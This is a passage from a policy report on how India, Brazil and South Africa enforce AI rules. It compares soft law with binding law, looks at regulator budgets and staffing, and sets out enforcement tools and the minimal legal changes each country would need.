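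Dependence on foreign models may well make governments cautious, but one of Dhar's own examples weakens the argument. He praises Peru for writing one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. Peru is a much smaller market than India or Brazil and has less bargaining power, so by his argument it should have found such a law harder to pass. Pressure from companies or foreign governments also does little to explain the South African case, where the minister withdrew the draft because it contained invented references.

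### Copying the form of an institution

The charters' wording draws heavily on international texts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance (2026)* points out that frameworks such as the OECD principles are spreading without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also reports concerns that rules modelled on European ones may fit those countries poorly and exceed their capacity to enforce them. India, Brazil and South Africa had more say than most, because all three belong to the G20 and UNESCO.

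The best-known theory of such copying comes from development economics. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) ask how governments can spend decades on reform without getting much better at carrying out policy. They take the term "isomorphic mimicry" from organisational sociology. The term comes from biology, where a harmless species may survive by looking like a dangerous one. An organisation does something similar when it adopts the form of a successful institution without performing its function.

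One explanation concerns how organisations earn legitimacy. A court can earn it by settling disputes, or by having the buildings and procedures of courts that work elsewhere. If funders and superiors reward appearance, the court's managers have little reason to risk trying something new. In the Solomon Islands, for example, an aid mission built a modern courthouse that was used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

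Pritchett and colleagues describe a second mechanism, "premature load bearing", that makes this worse. Reformers give a young organisation tasks that are too difficult for it, and its failure then undermines support for the reform. The researchers also calculated that the 15 weakest states would take 672 years to reach Singapore's administrative capability at their average pace since independence. The calculation assumes a constant pace, so it is better read as a measure of stagnation than as a forecast.

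They place India well above those states but also use its schools as an example. In 1996, researchers found 48% of teachers absent in rural areas of several Indian states. A national programme then improved buildings and enrolment, but preliminary results from a 2008 survey again showed 48% of teachers absent.

Under South Africa's withdrawn draft, an Ethics Board would have "enforced" ethical governance without legal powers, and the department proposed seven bodies before deciding how to divide the work among them. India's AI Governance and Economic Group similarly covers the subjects a regulator would, without any of a regulator's powers.

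There is no evidence that anyone rewarded these governments for appearances. In the original theory, aid donors provided the reward, but none of the three countries needs aid to write an AI policy. Governments could instead be rewarded with a better reputation. Dhar notes that 126 of the 135 governments in the index can point to some commitment on AI, and worries that this recognition reduces the pressure to protect people. His concern is plausible, but nobody has shown that such recognition influenced officials in these three countries.

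Some of the international texts that governments copied also lacked enforcement procedures. The OECD Recommendation has no complaints procedure, so a government that copied it in full would still not have had one. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing (2026)* makes a similar point about the international network of AI safety institutes, which has eleven members, only two of them (Kenya and Singapore) from the Global South. None of the institutes has a mandate to monitor AI systems already in use, and India's institute lacks one too. UNESCO's text did call for investigation and redress, so selective copying is a better explanation in that case.

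### The case for copying

In a 2013 note, *Of institutions and butterflies*, Krause, a budget specialist at the London think tank Overseas Development Institute, objected that copying often succeeds. In the late nineteenth century, Japan modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's. Governments rarely know exactly why a foreign institution works, so copying one that performs well and then adapting it is a reasonable way to start.

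Krause distinguishes this from two other kinds of imitation. In one, a government may copy insincerely because a donor will pay for it, which can be rational for the government. The more harmful kind is "institutional ventriloquism", in which the state is too fragmented to have its own plan and outside advisers write its reforms. In a study of eight post-conflict countries, seven had tried to introduce multi-year budget frameworks, and only one succeeded.

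Brazil's AI bill is closest to the Japanese example. Its drafters took the idea of risk categories from the EU, and senators then built the enforcement system around Brazil's existing regulators. Copying therefore explains Brazil's case poorly, because the Senate adopted enforcement machinery along with the principles and the bill still stalled. None of the three states was obviously voicing positions that foreign advisers had chosen. South Africa's department struggled to choose between policy options, but there is no sign that foreign advisers were choosing for it.

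Pritchett and colleagues accept some borrowing, but they stress that different institutions can perform the same function. Dutch schools, for example, get good results although the state funds a decentralised mix of schools instead of running them through a large ministry. By the same reasoning, a country without an AI regulator may still enforce the rules that matter. South African judges, for instance, needed only an old professional duty to deal with lawyers who cited invented cases.

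### What three cases can and cannot show

Three countries are too few to isolate a single cause among five overlapping explanations. In India, the desire for investment and industry's objections pushed the government in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. A minister who drops a rule after companies complain may have feared losing investment or been persuaded by their arguments.

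Comparisons within a country are more informative because its wealth, courts and trade partners stay much the same. Brazil's Chamber passed the digital markets bill but not the AI bill. India's MeitY made synthetic media rules binding within months of publishing voluntary principles for the rest of AI. A general lack of capacity or fear of American retaliation would have held back all of these measures. These cases suggest that the subject of a rule matters a great deal, and that governments find it easier to bind companies over a specific harm, such as deepfakes, than over AI as a whole.

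Governments chose non-binding texts, Indian officials gave economic growth as a reason, and objections changed particular clauses. Binding laws might plausibly have followed without these pressures, but we don't know that they would have.

### Is the gap peculiar to developing economies?

Most richer countries have more developed written rules, but in December 2026 much of their enforcement was still absent or had yet to begin. Poverty and dependence on foreign technology are therefore probably not the main cause.

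| Place | Instrument | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion act of May 2025 | Companies must cooperate with government measures. The government can look into harms and give advice, but the act has no fines. |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies must label some AI output and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. Fines can reach 30 million won (about US$20,000), but the government has suspended them for at least a year. |
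| European Union | AI Act of 2024 | Bans on certain uses apply. Legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. |
| United States | Voluntary commitments by AI companies since 2023 | There is no general federal AI law. Some states have binding rules, such as California's law on the most advanced models. |

Japan's approach is the closest to India's. Its parliament passed a law that gives the government a clearer basis for asking questions than India's Guidelines do. But the law sets no penalties, so a company that ignores official advice mainly risks bad publicity.

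South Korea, by contrast, has made the duties law before it starts to impose fines, so companies can see what they will have to do and have time to prepare. Pandey proposed a similar "sunrise clause" for India, which would delay enforcement of an AI law until the government had funded and staffed the oversight bodies. The delay could last too long, however, or fines of this size could never matter to a large company.

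Money, skill and bargaining power do not guarantee enforcement. The EU, one of the world's richest markets, delayed its duties for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards that companies were to follow were not ready, and partly because governments worried about competitiveness. The capacity and investment explanations therefore apply there too. The United States has more AI expertise than any other country and is home to most of the leading companies, yet Malhotra notes that voluntary pledges there produced more progress on technical safeguards than on consumer protection.

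The gap is still wider in poorer countries on average, judging by the figures of 22% and 58%. But a single law covering 27 countries, the EU's AI Act, accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the first and second editions of the index. The data end before legislators postponed the Act's main high-risk duties.

Older laws also complicate the comparison. US credit law lets people who are refused a loan demand specific reasons, and South Africa's credit act also entitles them to a reason. European data protection law often lets them insist on human involvement. A good credit law matters more to these applicants than their country's wealth.

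### Was soft law a sensible first stage?

The Indian government says in its defence that it avoided a premature law. According to Pandey, officials warned that an AI statute at this stage might be "half-baked", whereas a lighter framework would let them watch how companies used AI before setting their duties. If the framework was a real first stage, the government should have learned from it and then moved to the next one.

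India has begun to move toward binding rules. On 9 July 2026, eight months after the Guidelines came out, MeitY's secretary said the ministry would consult interested groups and start drafting AI regulation, Nadkarni reports. MeitY has also proposed making its written advisories binding on platforms, and took comments on the proposal until 7 May, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026).

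There is less sign that officials learned from the voluntary stage. They justified the change by citing new threats from the technology, not evidence of how Indian companies had behaved under the Guidelines. The national incident database, which was meant to supply such evidence, is not known to be operating. MeitY most recently attributed the delay of its consultation paper to developments in advanced models. That reason could justify waiting indefinitely, because there will always be newer models.

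The case for patience is stronger in Brazil. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the Chamber passed a bill that would have put broad principles into law without penalties. The Senate rejected that model, which gave it time to write a much stronger bill. But the 2021 strategy contributed little to this. Deputies had introduced their bill in 2020, before the strategy existed, and the jurists who wrote the stronger one drew on European law. Soft law and legislation developed side by side rather than in clear stages.

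AI systems also harm people while governments wait, and the delay is easier to defend when everyone knows how long it will last. South Korean companies know that fines could begin as early as January 2027. India's drafting committee suggested a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months, but MeitY is not known to have published one. Pandey says the likely result is a standoff in which companies wait to see whether the government is serious, while the government waits to see whether companies will regulate themselves.

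## The institutions that enforcement would need

The five elements of enforcement require seven kinds of work. Somebody has to write the specific duty and name who owes it. An investigating body has to receive complaints and also inspect systems on its own initiative. One body has to impose the sanction, and another has to hear the company's appeal. A court or other body has to compensate the person harmed. Since no single institution does all this, somebody also has to coordinate the regulators.

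| Function | India | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing specific duties | MeitY for platforms; financial regulators; nobody for hiring software | ANPD; sectoral regulators; electoral court | Information Regulator, through codes; sectoral regulators |
| Receiving complaints | Reserve Bank ombudsman; appeal committee for platform users; Data Protection Board has no members | ANPD; consumer agencies | Information Regulator; credit regulator; Human Rights Commission; Public Protector |
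| Inspecting systems | Financial regulators; nobody in most other fields | ANPD; sectoral regulators | Information Regulator; sectoral regulators |
| Imposing sanctions | Financial regulators; the Board from May 2027, if it has members | ANPD; sectoral regulators; courts | Information Regulator, usually only after an organisation ignores a notice; sectoral regulators |
| Hearing appeals | Specialised tribunals, then higher courts | ANPD's directors; courts | High Court; financial and consumer tribunals |
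| Compensating victims | Courts; Reserve Bank ombudsman | Courts | Courts, including equality courts |
| Coordinating regulators | AI Governance and Economic Group, which has no regulators as members | Nobody yet; the proposed SIA would | Nobody |

All three countries can hear appeals. Inspection is a larger problem, especially in India, where nobody outside finance has a clear mandate to examine a private company's software for unfair decisions.

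South Africa has many bodies that take complaints, but some are short of money or authority. The Public Protector, which investigates misconduct by state bodies, can order remedies that are binding unless a court sets them aside. This could help someone whose grant application was wrongly refused by an automated check. But Parliament of the Republic of South Africa's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (2026) records that the office has a workload of about 7,000 cases a year and money for only 358 of its 567 posts. The Human Rights Commission spends less than 4% of its budget on the programme that handles complaints. In May 2026 the Constitutional Court was still considering whether the Commission's recommendations are binding.

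### Budgets and staff

The table includes Britain's Information Commissioner's Office for scale. Like South Africa's Information Regulator, it covers both data protection and access to information, and the two countries have populations of similar size.

| Body | Latest budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| ANPD (Brazil) | Increased for 2026; no confirmed total | 218 in September 2025, including contractors and interns |
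| Information Regulator (South Africa) | 140.3 million rand for 2026/27 (about US$8 million) | No confirmed headcount; pay costs 108 million rand |
| Data Protection Board (India) | 100 million rupees for 2026/27 (about US$1 million) | Chairperson and four members planned; none appointed by mid-November 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute (India) | No separate figure | No confirmed headcount |
| Information Commissioner's Office (Britain) | More than £70 million a year in the mid-2020s | About 1,000 |

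South Africa's Information Regulator has less than a tenth of the British regulator's budget. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) allocates 22.4 million rand to data protection, and all but about 950,000 rand of that goes on pay. The Regulator lists low staff morale, the lack of a call centre and an inability to keep pace with technology among its weaknesses, and says that private companies recruit the specialists it trains. Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026) reports that the Regulator expects more than 3,000 breach notifications this financial year. The entire data protection budget would come to about 7,500 rand per notification if it were spent only on handling them.

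NewsX (2026) reports a budget of 10 crore rupees (100 million) for India's Data Protection Board, double the 5 crore Storyboard18 (2025) reported for the year before. The salaries of the chairperson and four members would take about a quarter of the 10 crore. The rest might support a small tribunal that decides cases from written submissions, but it would not pay for many engineers.

Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told ThePrint that India's budget does not show how much the government spent on the AI Safety Institute. The institute's parent programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has 1,000 crore rupees for 2026/27. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) notes that the government cut the previous year's allocation from 2,000 crore to 800 crore. The mission's original five-year plan allocated about 20 crore, or 0.2% of its budget, to "safe and trusted AI".

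Brazil has invested most visibly in staff. The ANPD had 50 civil servants in 2021 and 157 in 2025. It has since received approval for up to 213 temporary staff and 200 permanent specialists, and Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, estimate that its workforce could pass 400 in 2026. But many of the new staff will work on children's online safety, so the number available for AI is uncertain.

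### Three ways to divide the work

A single AI regulator would give people one place to complain and put scarce experts in one office. It could also inspect hiring software and the developers of general-purpose models, which sectoral regulators often cannot reach. But it would have to learn about banking, medicine and policing from the beginning, which takes years. Brazil's ANPD started work in 2020 with 36 posts and no permanent staff of its own. South Africa's Information Regulator, in its tenth year, still has not finalised the rules of procedure for the committee that considers data protection cases.

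Relying on sectoral regulators alone costs less at first, because their inspectors already know their fields. But each regulator has to find its own engineers. Suppose a competent inspection team needs five specialists. Ten regulators with separate teams would need 50, whereas a shared team of 15 might serve all ten if they did not all need it at once. The larger weakness is that some fields, such as hiring in India, have no regulator to inspect them.

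A coordinator above the sectoral regulators could supply the shared team and cover the fields that have no regulator. Brazil's proposed SIA would give the ANPD both roles. This model suits India, Brazil and South Africa because all three have strong financial regulators and few AI specialists. It works only if the coordinator can enforce rules in the unregulated fields and settle disputes about who handles a case. India's AI group is nominally a coordinator but can do neither, so regulation there remains sectoral in practice.

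Whichever design a country chooses, ministries can influence a regulator through appointments and money. DSCI's *FAQs on Data Protection Board* shows that India's central government may appoint Board members with experience in any field it considers useful, although at least one must be a legal expert. In Brazil, the president nominates the ANPD's five directors, who need the legislature's approval and now serve five-year terms, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026).

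South Africa has the most open appointments. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee interviewed seven candidates for two vacancies at the Information Regulator and agreed unanimously on its choices (Parliament of the Republic of South Africa (2026)). The Regulator's funding is less independent because it comes through the budget of the justice department, which is fighting the Regulator's 5 million rand fine in court. That funding fell by 0.3% after inflation in 2026/27. The Regulator also depends on the department for some of its computer systems. There is no evidence that the department has used this position to retaliate, but parliament could remove the temptation by funding the Regulator separately.

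Industry can influence regulators too. A regulator that deals with one industry every day may come to share its outlook, and its staff may hope for jobs there. This risk, known as capture, is greatest for sectoral regulators. A single AI regulator would meet a wider range of companies, but the largest developers would have a strong reason to seek its favour and would know more about their models than its staff. Under any of the designs, the risk would be lower if consumer groups had access to the same information as companies and could challenge a regulator's inaction in court.

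### From advice to the loss of a licence

A regulator with 200 staff cannot take every company to court, so it has to get most of them to comply without a formal case. The standard account of how to do this is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, which arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base, with advice and persuasion. If that fails, it moves up through warnings, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence withdrawal. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

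The regulator might first advise the bank with the unfair lending model to test its loan refusals. If the bank did nothing, the regulator would issue a written warning, then a fine, then an order to stop using the software. Most cases should end early. Starting with advice takes few resources and avoids antagonising companies that would have complied anyway.

Advice has much less effect if the bank knows that ignoring it has no consequences. Suppose testing and repairing the model would cost 2 million reais, and one in twenty banks that ignore the advice is fined. Ignoring the advice is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds 40 million reais. Brazil's maximum fine of 50 million is just high enough. In South Africa, the Information Regulator's advice carries little financial threat because a bank that obeys an enforcement notice usually pays no fine. Banks also care about lawsuits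 and their reputation, but those pressures depend on customers finding out.

South Africa's access-to-information law lacks the upper levels, and compliance is low. The Information Regulator, which also oversees this law, attributes this partly to the fact that there is no consequence for breaking it. The law requires organisations to file annual reports, but Michalsons reports that only 91 of the country's 257 municipalities had done so. Some small municipalities may lack the staff to file, so the missing sanction is probably not the only cause.

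A regulator that can impose an extreme sanction still needs intermediate ones. The Reserve Bank of India is unlikely to close a large bank over a biased model, because depositors would suffer, and the large bank knows this. The regulator could more credibly threaten to order the bank to suspend the model.

Regulators also need to act quickly. The ANPD decided three sanction cases in 2023, after an average of 474 days, and six in 2024, after an average of 609. It concluded none in 2025. A company that expects a two-year wait has less reason to fear a warning. The ANPD's preventive order against Meta took days, which suggests that regulators should be free to start with their stronger measures when harm is spreading quickly.

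### Cheaper tools and their record

Governments can start enforcement before they have a fully staffed regulator. Several existing institutions can obtain information about AI systems or force changes to them, and some have done so.

National audit offices have the best record of finding faults in government databases. In a report presented to parliament in 2022, India's Comptroller and Auditor General found that the agency behind the biometric identity system Aadhaar had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by late 2019. The software meant to prevent duplicates had let them through. In 2020, South Africa's Auditor-General found that the social security agency was checking applicants for pandemic grants against outdated records, so it refused some people who qualified. Auditors can demand files that a journalist or a rejected applicant would never see. South Africa's can also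 order binding remedies for serious financial irregularities, but none of these offices can audit a private bank's lending model.

With a public register of government AI, auditors and citizens would know which systems to examine. Brazil's courts come closest to having one, because the National Justice Council requires them to record their AI systems on a shared platform. The council counted 140 AI projects in 2023. There is no good evidence yet that the register has reduced errors. The law would also need to require that a register be kept current, because publication can lapse, as it did in São Paulo after two useful reports on the city's face recognition system.

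Buyers can set conditions before a system goes into use. São Paulo's audit court held up the Smart Sampa tender until the city had answered its questions, although this did not prevent later security failures. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has gone further with its own systems. Its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Policy of the Chamber of Deputies* (2026) is mandatory for staff and requires a risk review before a project starts, during development and once the system is running. The Chamber first planned only a guide to responsible use, but concluded that ethical principles needed defined roles and procedures. The policy is too new to have a record, and the Chamber has not yet voted on the AI bill that would apply to the rest of the country.

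Compulsory incident reports work best for events that a company can easily recognise. South Africa's duty to report data breaches has produced thousands of notifications. Since 2022 India has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Neither duty would reveal a lending model that refuses too many women, because no single refusal looks like an incident. A reporting rule for AI would need a measurable trigger, such as withdrawing a system because of errors or reversing a certain share of its decisions on review.

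An inquiry can reveal patterns that are not visible in individual complaints. In 2019 South Africa's Council for Medical Schemes, which regulates health insurers, appointed a panel after Black doctors complained that insurers' anti-fraud systems were targeting them. A statistician examined several years of records and found that Black practitioners were about 1.4 times as likely as others to be classed as having committed fraud, waste or abuse. The records did not state race, so the statistician inferred it from surnames, a method the insurers disputed. The panel's final report in 2025 still found racially discriminatory outcomes, but it could not order compensation. A refused loan applicant needs both an inquiry of this kind and a body that can act on its findings.

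Consumer bodies and public prosecutors can take up cases too small for one person to pursue. In 2018 Brazil's federal consumer protection department imposed a fine, initially 7.5 million reais, on the travel site Decolar.com for varying prices and offers by customers' location. In January 2025 India's consumer authority sent notices to the taxi apps Ola and Uber over claims that they charged iPhone and Android users different fares. Both companies denied it, and no penalty has been reported. Brazilian prosecutors can also sue on behalf of the public or negotiate binding settlements, so they are a useful substitute where no regulator exists.

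Collective lawsuits have produced some of the clearest results in all three countries: the recheck of Telangana's ration cards, the damages against São Paulo's metro operator and the ruling on South Africa's grant rules. These lawsuits are slow, and in Brazil collective damages often go to a public fund instead of the people affected. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) gives the ANPD a seat on the council of the federal fund, which may help finance data protection projects.

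### The smallest set of changes

Data protection law, which already covers lending and hiring, is the quickest way to complete the five elements. It would leave out much police work and many harms that do not involve a decision about a person, so it can serve as a minimum but cannot replace a general AI law.

| Element | India | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | Define the test that a company's check of its algorithms must meet | Define what a review of an automated decision must include | Issue a code on what lenders and employers must test and explain |
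| Named party | Designate the large data holders that owe the duty | Already in the law | Already in the law |
| Power to investigate | Appoint the Board's five members | Already in the law; hire the approved staff | Already in the law; finish the committee's rules of procedure |
| Sanction | Already in the law, from May 2027 | Already in the law; decide cases faster | Allow a fine for a first breach |
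| Remedy | Add rights to an explanation, a review and compensation | Already in the law | Already in the law |

India's government could make the first three changes without parliament, by amending the data protection rules, designating companies and filling the Board's seats. It could then refer a suspected case to the Board, but only parliament could add the remedy.

Brazil needs the fewest changes in law. The ANPD can rule that a review must involve more than rerunning the same model, and set a deadline for the company's answer. It would have a weaker legal basis for requiring a human reviewer in every case because of the 2019 veto. The main obstacle is the ANPD's low output. It completed neither of the two regulatory agenda items it had planned to finish in 2025.

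South Africa's Information Regulator could issue the code itself. It plans to finish the committee's rules and send the justice minister its proposed amendments to the data protection law between January and March 2027. Only parliament can give it the power to fine a company for a first breach.
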